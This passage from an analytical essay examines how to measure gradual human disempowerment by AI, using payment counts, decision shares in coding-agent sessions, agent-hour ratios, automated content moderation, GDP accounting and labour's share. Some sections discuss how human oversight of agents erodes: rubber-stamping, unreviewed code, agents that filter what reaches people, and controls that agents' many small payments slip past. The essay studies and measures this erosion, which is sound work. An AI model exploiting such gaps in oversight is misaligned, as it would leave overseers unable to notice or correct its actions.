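Gross value can also mislead. High-frequency trading firms have for years accounted for much of the value of US stock trading, but they own little of US companies because they sell nearly everything they buy. Ordinary software also pays salaries and rent on fixed dates, in amounts a person has already set. Counting either kind of transaction would make AI's share look large without showing that humans had lost any influence.

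A more useful figure would be the share of all spending on goods and services for which an AI system chose the seller or the amount and no person approved the purchase. It would exclude transfers between accounts with the same owner. Nobody yet publishes this figure, which is close to the measure of unsupervised AI spending that Kulveit and colleagues proposed. It would not show whether people could stop or reverse the spending, which depends on decision authority.

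The share by count is still useful for judging whether people can supervise what agents do. Spending 30 seconds reviewing each of the million one-cent payments would take over 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work, and no firm would pay for that to check $10,000 of spending. Hodge points out that controls designed for people work badly for agents, because agents' payments fall below nearly every value at which the controls apply and exceed nearly every limit on the number of payments. As the share by count rises, firms have to rely more on spending caps and automatic monitoring, and an error that repeats in small amounts may continue for a long time before a person sees it.

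## How many decisions do AI systems make, and can people overrule them?

Decisions are harder to count than payments because a decision has no natural unit. If a bank's software refuses 1,000 loan applications under one rule, an analyst could count 1,000 decisions by the software or one by the manager who approved the rule. A programmer who asks an agent for a web page might make one choice while the agent makes fifty, from the layout to the file names. The total can vary greatly depending on how finely the analyst divides the work.

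It can also be unclear who made a decision. When an agent works out a plan and a person types "yes", the decision isn't the agent's alone, because the person could have refused. But counting it as the person's treats a careless "yes" the same as a considered one. Company records usually name whoever approved the plan, so they probably understate how much AI decides.

### Who decides in a Claude Code session

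Coding sessions are a good place to try to count decisions because the transcript records the whole exchange between the person and the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A Claude model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and sorted them into planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) and execution decisions (such as which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run). It then credited each decision to the person or to Claude.

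On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions but 20% of the execution decisions. Anthropic concludes that people decide what to build and Claude decides how to build it. That is a fair description of the typical session, but the 30% of planning decisions that Claude made could include important ones, such as when the work is good enough to stop.

Combining the two classes into one figure causes trouble. If a session contains P planning decisions and E execution decisions, and Claude makes the average share of each, then

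Claude's share of all decisions = (0.3 × P + 0.8 × E) / (P + E)

In a session with 5 planning decisions and 20 execution decisions, Claude makes 1.5 of the planning decisions and 16 of the execution decisions, or 70% of the total. The person makes the other 3.5 planning decisions, which is 70% of that group. It would therefore be correct to say either that AI makes 70% of the decisions in the session or that people make 70% of the decisions about what to do.

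The total also depends on how finely the model divides the work. The table describes the same session three times, changing only how the execution decisions are divided.

| Division of the execution work | Planning decisions | Execution decisions | Claude's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 5 | 5 | 55% |
| As in the example | 5 | 20 | 70% |
| Very fine | 5 | 80 | 77% |

Claude's share of the total could be anywhere from 30% to 80% depending on the mix, so the two separate shares are much more informative.

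Even those figures average each session's share, so a short session counts as much as a long one. Suppose a person makes both planning decisions in a short session and 4 of the 10 in a long one. The average of 100% and 40% is 70%, but the person made only 6 of the 12 decisions, or 50%. If people delegate more planning in longer sessions, the published average overstates the share of all planning decisions that people make.

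The sample leaves out sessions in which another program runs Claude Code or a user submits a single prompt and waits for the result. Anthropic says this non-interactive use is a substantial part of activity. People give little direction once such sessions have started, so including them would probably raise Claude's share. But a transcript doesn't contain decisions people made beforehand, such as whether the company needed the software at all.

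Nobody has a reliable way to check the attributions either. Automatic records can show that a session changed some code, but not whose idea the change was. Anthropic reports that its classifiers' labels match a stronger model's on the majority of sessions, which is a fairly low standard. It also reports that the sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be treated as correct.

The classifier records who made each decision, but not who could have reversed it. A user who lets Claude choose every file can still stop the session or throw away the result. Decision authority includes the power to reject a choice, so a user could keep full authority while Claude makes 80% of execution decisions. Claude's share could also be 80% when the user no longer understands the code well enough to object.

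### Six agent hours for every employee hour

Another way to estimate how far people still direct AI is to compare the time agents spend working with the time people have to supervise them. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison at the company, using employment records, logs of AI use, surveys, calendars and interviews. By August 2026, the agents that employees directed were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study. Agents therefore worked 86% of all hours in the company and 95% in the research organisation.

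Park also explains that the study calculated the ratio by counting the hours of interactive sessions that employees started, including the time of any subagents (helpers that an agent starts for part of a job) but leaving out waits of more than 30 minutes. It then divided the weekly total by 40 hours per employee, so a ratio of six means 240 agent hours per employee per week. An employee could reach that by running six agents throughout a normal working week, or one or two day and night.

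Accounts of the study differ on when agents first worked more hours than people, apparently because there are two kinds of agent to count. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, in *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, reports that the combined hours of self-running agents and agents directed by employees first exceeded human hours in March 2026. The six-to-one figure for August covers only directed agents. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which relies on the Guardian's coverage, gives the month as May. The later date would make sense if it refers only to directed agents, since their hours alone should take longer to exceed human hours, but the article doesn't specify which agents it means. March is the better-supported date for all agents together.

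A second disagreement concerns how long agents wait for people. The Fortune article *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that waiting for human input took up 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions, but its short description attributes 80% of the delays to such waiting. In a 100-minute session, the first version means that the agent waited for 80 minutes. Under the second, if the session had only 10 minutes of delays, people would have caused 8 of them. Park and 华尔街见闻 both give the figure as a share of session time, so the first version is almost certainly right.

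The six-to-one ratio may overstate how much agents work, because the calculation leaves out only waits of more than 30 minutes and shorter ones may count as agent hours. If 80% of the counted time were waiting, agents would have worked 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 hours for every employee hour. The real figure is probably higher, because the longest waits are already excluded and subagents presumably take most of their instructions from other agents. Still, the possible idle time makes the ratio a poor measure of how much work AI does and an even worse measure of how much it decides.

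Wilmers and colleagues describe human attention as the bottleneck for what agents produce. Some of that limit may be worth keeping as a guard against slow failure, because an agent that stops to ask a question leaves a decision to a person. A company could cut the time agents spend waiting by letting them proceed without an answer. Waiting time alone doesn't show how much authority people retain, because an agent may also be idle after it has finished its job and before anyone checks on it. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, adds that the study never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business.

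### Too much to read

The study also estimates how long employees would need to read everything their agents write in a week:

reading hours = (output tokens × 0.75 words per token) / (250 words per minute × 60)

Non-technical employees spend about half the working week reading. Twenty hours of reading is equivalent to 300,000 words, or 400,000 tokens. Hochstein gives the figures for individual departments.

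| Department | Hours needed to read a week's output | Percentage of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

Reading it all would take an engineer more than the 168 hours in a week. This estimate assumes that people read code and contracts as fast as ordinary prose, so it understates the time needed.

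People don't have to read everything AI agents write to stay in charge. The head of a large department doesn't read every email the staff send, and much of what an agent writes is of no lasting interest. But people do need a way to find the parts that matter, and one engineer in the study complained that agents present trivial requests as urgently as serious ones.

Employees have responded by building tools to manage the agents. Such work, which the study calls meta-work, rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. Bot Mutiny gives the 22% as a share of employees' time, but Quiroz-Gutierrez and 华尔街见闻 describe it as a share of sessions. The figure is approximate because an automated classifier produced it from a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries.

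Hochstein's examples of meta-work include an agent that sorts other agents' requests, and agents that review one another's output. These are sensible ways to save people's attention, but they also give the agents some authority. An agent that decides which questions reach a person influences what that person gets to decide, as a chief of staff does. Building such a system counts as human management in the meta-work figure. That may well be right, but the system could leave its builder with fewer decisions than before.

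The study contains one rough measure of how often people undo an agent's choices. Wilmers and colleagues compared code written by agents with code written by hand that the same employee committed in the same month and directory. Park reports no difference between the two in how much code employees reverted or deleted within 90 days. This is a better comparison than one between different programmers, who may work on very different problems. But like the reverts that He and colleagues counted, the result is reassuring about quality only if people look at the code.

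### Criticism of the Anthropic study

Anthropic published the study in October 2026, shortly before its expected stock-market listing. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's coverage, the Yale social scientist Julián Posada said the study was written from the perspective of a company that wants investment, and noted that no outside auditors had assessed it. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute found it strange to call human attention a bottleneck, and thought it shortsighted to hire fewer beginners while shifting software work to AI.

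The second complaint is about the study's most widely reported result, that the share of junior employees among new technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026. In an April survey, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software-engineering managers said they had reduced hiring because of AI. Morgan Frank, whose comparison of exposure scores came up earlier, told the Guardian that conditions in AI-exposed jobs had worsened before ChatGPT existed. He mentioned cuts to staff hired during the pandemic, and employers who blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway.

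Frank's remarks were about the wider labour market, and his explanations fit Anthropic less well. The company tripled in size within a year, so it was hardly correcting for overhiring in 2021. It may still have wanted more experienced staff for reasons other than AI, as growing companies often do. Posada's point about auditing is harder to answer. Anthropic released totals and charts without the underlying data, so outsiders can't test how much the six-to-one ratio would change if, for example, all waiting time were excluded. A motive to impress investors is a good reason to want that test, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

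### Automated decisions about online content

Some of the largest published counts of automated decisions concern posts and product listings. Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires a platform to give users reasons when it removes or restricts their content, and Article 24 provides for a public database of those reasons (*Trading nuance for scale?*, 2025). The European Commission has run the database since 25 September 2023.

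In early September 2026, the front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed about 3.8 billion statements of reasons from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days. It classed 43% of the decisions as fully automated. That is about 1.6 billion decisions in six months, or nine million a day, which is too many for any workforce to examine each one carefully.

Most of these decisions are less important than the phrase "content moderation" suggests. According to *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, which reorganises the data by platform and month, a few marketplaces account for most of the volume, and Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month. At 200 million a month, it would account for almost a third of the total. If Google Shopping changed how it files its statements, the 43% could move by many points even if social networks moderated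 political speech exactly as before.

The count also leaves out decisions to do nothing. If a filter checks a million posts and removes 1,000, the platform files 1,000 statements and none for the 999,000 posts left up. "Fully automated" is also a broader category than AI. A program that blocks every listing containing a forbidden word is fully automated, but needs no more intelligence than the trading programs of 2010. Conversely, the remaining 57% can include removals that an AI system recommended and a moderator approved within seconds.

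Unlike most activity shares, this one counts decisions that people have a legal right to challenge. The Act lets users complain to the platform, which is not allowed to settle the complaint by automated means alone. The headline figures don't include the share of decisions reversed after a complaint. A low reversal rate could mean that the filters work well, or that users don't bother to complain about a missing product listing. The rate would still be useful alongside the 43%, particularly if researchers could separate decisions that mattered to someone from routine delistings.

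### Using more AI while keeping control

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short forum post, argues that even if researchers could measure exactly how many decisions AI makes, they would still not know whether people had lost power. Many proposed measures of gradual disempowerment track how widely people adopt AI, but people can adopt a technology because it lets them do more of what they want. If everyone used AI to write all their code, many of them would be happy with the change and would have lost nothing important.

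In Claude Code, a prompt sets off about ten actions by Claude on average, such as reading a file or running a command. This number might seem to reflect how much control people have given up. It is about 16 in sessions where Claude makes over 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight in sessions where the user keeps over 80% of the execution decisions.

But the number of actions also rises with the user's knowledge. A prompt in a typical novice session sets off about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in an expert session. Experts can describe what they want precisely, so Claude can do more before it needs another instruction. Part of the difference comes from the kinds of work experts bring. After Anthropic controlled for the type and value of the task and several other factors, each step up its five-point scale of expertise came with 9% more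 actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that amounts to about 41% more actions and 63% more output, well below the raw gap.

Users with more expertise also got better results. In comparable sessions, users at the intermediate level or above achieved success that could be verified from the transcript, such as passing tests, 28% to 33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. A Claude model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so some of the link between them may come from how it reads transcripts. Even so, counting an agent's actions can't show whether a long run of independent work means that the user knew exactly what to ask for or left the thinking to the agent.

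The forum post mentions POWER, a measure from research on AI agents that could serve as a mathematical definition of empowerment. It is based on how well an agent could do, on average, across many possible goals. A person with money and free time scores highly because those help with almost anything. But the measure assumes that the agent makes the best possible use of every option. Suppose an AI system gave someone a remote control for the universe with unlabelled buttons. That person's POWER would be enormous, because some sequence of presses would achieve almost any given goal, but in practice they could do very little without knowing which buttons to press.

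A reply to the post compares this with music. Someone who writes a sound's raw waveform in code can produce any sound, but most composers can do much more with a piano. The comparison suggests looking at what people can achieve with the understanding they have, which is closer to what we care about but much harder to calculate.

### Prediction and self-report

The forum post suggests collecting more practical evidence alongside adoption figures, such as tests of whether people can predict important features of a system's behaviour. In its example, an artist who can realise a particular vision has more power than one who types prompts and picks the best result, even if the pictures are equally good.

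A test of this kind needs a sensible baseline. If a lending system refuses 90% of applicants, a loan officer who predicts a refusal every time will be right 90% of the time without understanding anything about the system. Researchers could show the officer pairs of similar applicants of whom the system accepted only one, so that guessing would be right half the time. An officer who picked the accepted applicant in 85% of pairs would know something about how the system works.

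Being able to predict a decision is still different from having control over it. A prisoner can predict the prison's timetable very accurately but can't change it. Patients often can't predict what a good surgeon will do, yet they give up little control by trusting one they are free to refuse. Poor prediction is more worrying when someone is supposed to check the system, because a supervisor who has no idea what to expect will find it hard to notice when something is wrong.

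Researchers can also ask people whether they feel they have lost control. Interviews are especially useful for finding out why a number has changed, and Wilmers and colleagues used 17 interviews to interpret their statistics. One employee described an army of Claudes all wanting attention, which a measure of agent hours would not have shown. But people can only report losses they notice. In Anthropic's earlier market experiment, most people whose weaker agent got them worse deals didn't realise it. Self-reports could also overstate the loss, since somebody tired of answering agents' questions may feel powerless while still making all the important choices.

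### Do reviewers catch planted errors?

The forum post's last suggestion is a way to test for rubber-stamping, where people approve AI decisions without really assessing them. Researchers would send a reviewer examples that ought to be rejected and count how many the reviewer catches. Airport security tests screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into scans of ordinary luggage.

It is hard to tell from approval rates alone whether reviewers are rubber-stamping an AI system's recommendations. If the system makes 20 mistakes in every 1,000 recommendations, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of them and a reviewer who never looks approves 100%. Someone who doesn't know the error rate couldn't tell which reviewer was which. Researchers can tell them apart by adding 20 errors of their own, because the perfect reviewer will catch all 20 and the other will catch none.

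Most reviewers would fall somewhere in between, and measuring them takes more than a handful of examples. If a reviewer catches 8 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate of the detection rate is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to over 60%. The researchers also have to record how many sound recommendations the reviewer rejects, because someone who rejects everything will catch every planted error. The planted errors should also be about as hard to spot as real ones, because a reviewer who catches contracts with a missing page could still miss most contracts with one unfavourable clause.

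The workplace evidence suggests some rubber-stamping but doesn't measure it directly. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, people came to review a smaller share of pull requests and to comment on fewer of them. Nobody looked at the unreviewed changes at all, which is even less oversight than rubber-stamping. When a reviewer left no comment, they may have approved the change without reading it, or read it closely and found nothing to correct. Anthropic's reading estimates show that engineers can't be examining everything, but not how well they examine what they choose to read. With modest effort, a team could test how carefully its reviewers read by planting errors in the code, provided that somebody removed them before it went into use.

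A commenter on the forum post, who has also written a paper on failures of oversight, replied that this kind of test would probably catch many failures, but mainly ones that are expected and easy to set up. It would also miss the reasons institutions don't act on what their reviewers find. A company may ignore a warning because acting on it would create legal liability, or respond too slowly to a fault that somebody has correctly identified.

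The objection is a strong one, because it concerns the difference between noticing an error and having the authority to reverse it. The chance that an organisation corrects an error is roughly

P(corrected) = P(noticed) × P(acted on, once noticed)

Suppose a bank's reviewers notice 90% of wrongful loan refusals, but the bank reopens only 30% of the cases they report because its lawyers worry about admitting fault. The bank then corrects 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of the errors. A test with planted errors would score the reviewers at 90% and make human oversight look excellent. Retraining them until they noticed every error would raise the correction rate by only three percentage points, to 30%, while changing the bank's policy on reopening cases could more than double it.

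Researchers could extend the test by recording how long each planted error lasts before someone with the power to correct it does so. This delay is particularly important for automated systems because they keep acting in the meantime. If a filter wrongly removes 1,000 posts an hour and a moderator notices immediately, but the platform takes three days to approve a change, the filter will have removed another 72,000 by then.

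## How much of economic output comes from AI?

Lines of code, payments and decisions have no common unit, so they cannot be added together. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the dollar value of the final goods and services an economy produces in a year. AI's share of GDP would therefore be a convenient summary of how much of the economy AI runs, and Kulveit and colleagues propose it as one of their indicators.

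No statistical office publishes the share of economic output that comes from AI. The figures people quote for AI's part in the economy usually measure what companies spend on building AI or what AI companies earn. The output that AI systems produce is different from both and much harder to measure.

### Investment and revenue

Investment is the largest of these figures. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts US spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects an average of 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, which would make the AI boom larger relative to the economy than the railway or electrification booms.

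A data centre adds to GDP when a company builds it, even if nobody ever uses the AI inside. It adds much less than it costs, because GDP leaves out imports. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $75 million on imported equipment, GDP rises by $25 million. Furman assumes this 75% import share in a simulation with the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy. By the third quarter of 2026, data-centre investment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but in the simulation it had raised GDP by only about 0.3%.

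Federal Reserve staff also find that imports offset much of the spending. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a working paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues that the Fed published in November 2026, estimates that about half the spending goes on imports, according to 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the paper. At that share, the direct contribution to GDP would be twice as large as under Furman's assumption, but only half of what companies spend.

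The national accounts don't report AI separately, so even the investment figure is an estimate. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Fed note from July, adds up software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then adjusts for trade. Those categories include a lot of spending unrelated to AI. Company accounts have the same problem. Servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025, partly because Amazon also owns many warehouses.

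Revenue is a better guide to how much AI is worth to its users. Carollo and colleagues report that companies that make AI models now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's gross output. Gross output counts all sales, including sales to other businesses, without subtracting what the seller bought. If an AI company sells $100 of services and pays a cloud provider $60 for computing, its gross output is $100 but it adds only $40 of value.

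Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, avoid this double counting by imagining all AI activity on an island that trades with the human economy. The island sells AI services, trains models for its own future use, and buys in electricity and labour. What remains after those purchases is its "AI GDP". For the United States in 2025, in billions of dollars, the sum is

164.4 (services) + 109.6 (training) − 11.9 (electricity) − 11.3 (labour) ≈ 251

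This is about 0.8% of US GDP. The estimate is rough because AI companies disclose little. Korinek and McKelvey inferred the amount of computing from data centres' electricity use, assumed half of it went to training, and assumed customers paid 1.5 times the cost of the other half. Training is an investment, so only the $164 billion for services represents work that AI did for customers.

### Half the tasks for 2% of the money

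Even with complete accounts from every AI company, we would not know how much output AI produces. Suppose a firm pays someone $100,000 a year for a job made up of ten equally valuable tasks. AI takes over five of them for a total of $1,000, and the firm pays a person $50,000 to do the other five. AI now does half the tasks but accounts for about 2% of the $51,000 the firm pays.

Either number could reasonably be called the AI share of output. The share by payment is easier to calculate, and Korinek and McKelvey's 0.8% is a share of this kind. The share by work is closer to what matters in slow-failure scenarios, but calculating it requires deciding what the work is worth. Valuing the work at the wage a person used to earn for it makes sense for the five tasks above. It makes less sense if an agent summarises 10,000 meetings that nobody would have paid a person to summarise.

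Falling prices widen the gap between AI's share of the tasks and its share of the payments. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, the research group Epoch AI (September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If use rose 20-fold while the price fell 13-fold, spending would rise by only about 54% (20/13 ≈ 1.54). In the example of the $100,000 job, a 13-fold fall in price would cut the AI bill from $1,000 to $77. AI's share of the payments would drop to 0.15%, although it still did half the tasks.

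Korinek and McKelvey's price index falls even faster. They tracked the cheapest model at each level of benchmark performance and found that the price per token fell about 35-fold a year. Answers also became about 2.2 times longer each year, so the price of a comparable answer fell about 16-fold a year. Spending on the computing behind AI services rose 2.4-fold in 2025, which implies that the quantity of services, adjusted for quality, rose about 39-fold.

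The same adjustment makes AI GDP grow 27-fold a year after inflation. Measured in 2023 prices, it reaches $31 trillion in 2025, roughly the size of the whole US economy, whereas without the price adjustment it is under 1% of the economy. The $31 trillion figure overstates what AI produced because it values 2025 output at prices from 2023, when people would have bought far less of it. It also assumes that better benchmark scores make AI correspondingly more valuable, which Korinek and McKelvey consider uncertain.

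AI might do most of an economy's work but cost so little that its share by payment is very small. Low cost is also one of the conditions for slow failure, so this measure could mislead in the case that matters most.

### How many firms use AI, and how much

Adoption surveys measure use instead of payments. In the official US source, the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the Census Bureau asks firms whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. About 20% report that they did, while the figures in other surveys cited by Carollo and colleagues range from 58% to 78%.

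Much of the difference comes from the size of firms. TechInformed, a technology news site, explains that an adoption rate of 18% can be consistent with one of 78% if the second weights each firm by its number of employees. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of US firms but account for 56.2% of employment. Those with fewer than 50 make up 95% of firms and account for 26.6% of employment.

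Weighting is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 18% and 78%, though. Suppose 18% of firms use AI, including every firm with 50 or more employees. Then about 14% of smaller firms use it, and if those smaller adopters are typical in size for their group, all the adopters together employ about 77% of workers. So weighting alone could raise the figure to nearly 78% only if practically every medium-sized and large firm uses AI. Differences in the questions and samples probably explain part of the gap.

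Other definitions give different rates. More than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). That figure seems to come from the corporate-card company Ramp, whose customers may not be typical. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports a 69% rate from a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries.

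Adoption rates may count a firm that once used a chatbot to draft a job advertisement the same as a firm whose agents write most of its code, so intensity of use is more informative. That intensity is low. More than 40% of workers used AI at work by early 2026, but only about 10% used it every day, according to 金融界's summary. Firms tend to confine AI to a few functions such as IT, marketing and finance. They use it relatively little in research and development, where it might do most for long-run growth. Both a survey of workers by Bick and colleagues and a survey of executives in *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) describe adoption as widespread but shallow.

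### Small effects on productivity and employment

If AI were producing a large part of the economy's output, output per hour of human work should be rising unusually fast. Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on total productivity has been small so far, and that the recent pickup in US productivity growth mostly began before generative AI spread. They did most of their analysis in June 2026, so it provides little evidence about the second half of the year.

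Soto and colleagues found that productivity has grown faster in the sectors most exposed to AI, such as information and finance, than in sectors such as construction. But the trends have been fairly consistent over time, so AI is not an obvious cause of the difference. They describe the economy as in a buildout phase, with broad displacement of workers yet to begin.

Some economists think AI has already begun to raise productivity. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity in that sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, changed his assessment in March 2026 after a large upward revision to the national figures, which he thinks show the first gains from AI. Furman also believes a small effect has begun, though he calls the signs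 debatable.

The result for the information sector is roughly what one would expect first. But that sector includes software companies, so some of the increase may come from AI companies that sell a lot with few employees. The evidence would be stronger if productivity growth also sped up in sectors that only buy AI.

Executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues perceive larger gains than those measured. The executives may be too optimistic, or the statistics may miss some of the benefit. Soto and colleagues point out that statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue. If an accounting firm uses AI to do the same work and charges 20% less, and the price statistics miss the cut, its measured output falls by 20%. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Rinehart (2026) also cautions that time saved on a task does not automatically raise the firm's productivity.

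Carollo and colleagues find that the effects on employment are small and mixed too. The clearest is a fall in employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI, mainly because firms hire fewer of them. In a New York Fed survey cited in the paper, firms were more likely to retrain staff whose jobs AI might affect than to lay them off.

### From savings on tasks to productivity

Economists often use Hulten's theorem, named after Charles Hulten, to estimate what savings on individual tasks should add up to. In its simplest form,

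productivity gain ≈ Σ (task's share of GDP × proportional cost saving on that task)

where Σ means the sum over all the tasks that AI makes cheaper. Suppose AI cuts the cost of customer support by 40%, of programming by 30% and of bookkeeping by 50%, and that these make up 2%, 3% and 1% of GDP. The gain is

0.02 × 0.4 + 0.03 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.022

or 2.2%. If the change takes ten years, it adds only about 0.2 percentage points a year to growth. The reasoning is that cheaper customer support frees workers and equipment worth 0.8% of GDP, which can then produce something else. If the workers can't find other work of similar value, the economy gains less.

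Anthropic's estimate of 1.8 percentage points a year, made before it allowed for Claude's failures, comes from this kind of calculation. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, used a similar method and reached a much lower figure. The Richmond Fed quotes his conclusion that "it is difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains" from the tasks current models are meant to do, and contrasts it with Erik Brynjolfsson's view that the potential gains are massive. The formula can't settle this disagreement because people can enter very different estimates of which tasks AI affects and how much it saves.

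It also works only for small changes, because it treats each task's share of GDP as fixed. Imagine that AI cuts the cost of tasks worth 10% of GDP by 99%. The formula gives a gain of 9.9%. In a standard model that lets the shares change, output is multiplied by

[0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01^(1 − σ)]^(1/(σ − 1))

where σ is again the elasticity of substitution, here a measure of how easily the economy can use more of the cheap tasks in place of everything else. (When σ is exactly 1, the formula needs a limit, which gives 0.01^(−0.1), or about 1.58.)

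| σ | Rise in output | Cheap tasks' share of spending afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 0.11% |
| 0.25 | 15% | 0.35% |
| 1 | 58% | 10% |
| 2 | 990% | 92% |

The value of 0.25 is Demirer and colleagues' estimate for the stages of software production, and nobody knows whether it applies to the whole economy. The AI's quality and price are the same in every row. If the other tasks are hard to replace, they limit output, and AI's share of spending falls almost to zero. If they are easy to replace, output rises nearly elevenfold and almost all spending goes to AI.

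The formula also leaves out gains from new things, because it counts only savings on things the economy already does. A new drug or a new kind of software could raise output a great deal without making any existing task cheaper. In Baslandze and colleagues' survey, the gains seem to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cost cutting.

### Tests for an economic singularity

In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus asked how anyone would recognise an approaching "economic singularity", in which improvements in computing and AI make growth speed up rapidly. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Transformation Tracker* lists his six tests:

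- capital, such as machines and software, can readily replace labour (σ above 1 in a model like the one above);
- productivity growth rises;
- capital's share of income rises;
- the capital stock rises relative to output, perhaps at an accelerating rate;
- information technology makes up a rising share of capital;
- a rising amount of productivity growth goes unrecorded in the standard accounts.

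Nordhaus concluded at the time that the singularity was not near. The Stanford researchers now update a version of his tests every month. They dropped the first and last tests because there are no timely data for them. They also dropped the fourth because, if machines became productive enough, output might grow faster than the capital stock, and the ratio of capital to output would fall. They added other series, including interest rates and energy use, for a total of twelve indicators.

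Each indicator is assessed by fitting a trend to its data up to 2019 and then simulating how the series would have fluctuated around its 2010 level if nothing had changed. A recent value at or above the 80th percentile of the simulations counts as mild evidence of transformation, and one at or above the 95th as strong evidence. The ratings for 1 July 2026 were as follows.

| Evidence | Indicators |
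|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information technology as a share of equipment; software as a share of software and research assets; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, labour productivity, total factor productivity and energy use; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |

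The lab concludes that there is currently no decisive evidence of transformation. That seems right, and the case for transformation may be even weaker than the table suggests. Both indicators with a strong rating have been rising for many years. The lab deliberately compares them with their 2010 levels, so the continuation of an old trend counts as evidence. If all twelve series had only fluctuated around their 2010 levels, we would expect two or three to receive a mild or strong rating by chance. Six received one, but several of those six measure closely related things.

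Some of the mild evidence may also come from building AI rather than using it. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) reports that investment in data centres is pushing rates up. Data centres need electricity and information equipment before they do much for productivity elsewhere. An earlier version, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Takeoff Tracker*, rated interest rates neutral and reached the same overall verdict. The indicators of growth in output and productivity, which would most directly reflect a large amount of AI output, are all neutral.

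### Labour's share of income

Labour's share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work, and capital's share is roughly the rest. Labour's share is relevant to slow failure because a government has more reason to look after citizens whose work it depends on. Korinek and McKelvey add that income and payroll taxes provide much of the government revenue in rich countries. A large and lasting fall in labour's share would show that people were being paid a smaller part of what the economy produced, whether or not statisticians could identify the AI systems responsible.

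The fall might come very late, as the $100,000 job illustrates. Suppose each of its ten tasks costs $10,000 if a person does it and $200 if AI does it, and the firm has no other costs. The table shows labour's share of the firm's revenue as AI takes over more tasks. In the middle column, competition forces the firm to cut its price to match its costs. In the last column, the firm still charges $100,000 and keeps the savings as profit.

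| Tasks AI does | Labour's share if the price falls | Labour's share if the price stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 98% | 50% |
| 8 | 93% | 20% |
| 9 | 85% | 10% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% |

If the firm passes its savings on to customers through lower prices, workers still receive most of its revenue. Labour's share falls by only 15 percentage points as AI takes over the first nine tasks, then by the remaining 85 when AI takes over the tenth. If the firm keeps the savings, labour's share falls steadily, so the decline is a much earlier warning. Real markets are presumably somewhere in between. Wages would also change, and could fall sooner if displaced workers competed for the remaining tasks.

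A gradual fall in labour's share would also be hard to attribute to AI, since capital's share was rising long before ChatGPT. The boom in data centres also creates work for builders and engineers, which may support wages while it lasts. Korinek and McKelvey warn that if AI becomes a close enough substitute for labour, its growth could appear in the headline statistics quite abruptly. A finance ministry that had based its revenue projections on the effects of AI taking over the first nine tasks would then have little time to prepare for the effects of it taking over the tenth.

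## Do activity shares track competence better than benchmarks do?

At the end of 2026, tests of AI models show much faster progress than statistics about their use. The best scores on several benchmarks have multiplied within a year or two. But only about a fifth of US firms tell the Census Bureau they use AI, and Federal Reserve economists have so far found small effects on productivity. Either benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do for an employer or activity shares are slow to reflect it, and there is evidence for both.

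### METR's time horizons

METR calculates a time horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths, mostly in software. In its basic form, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

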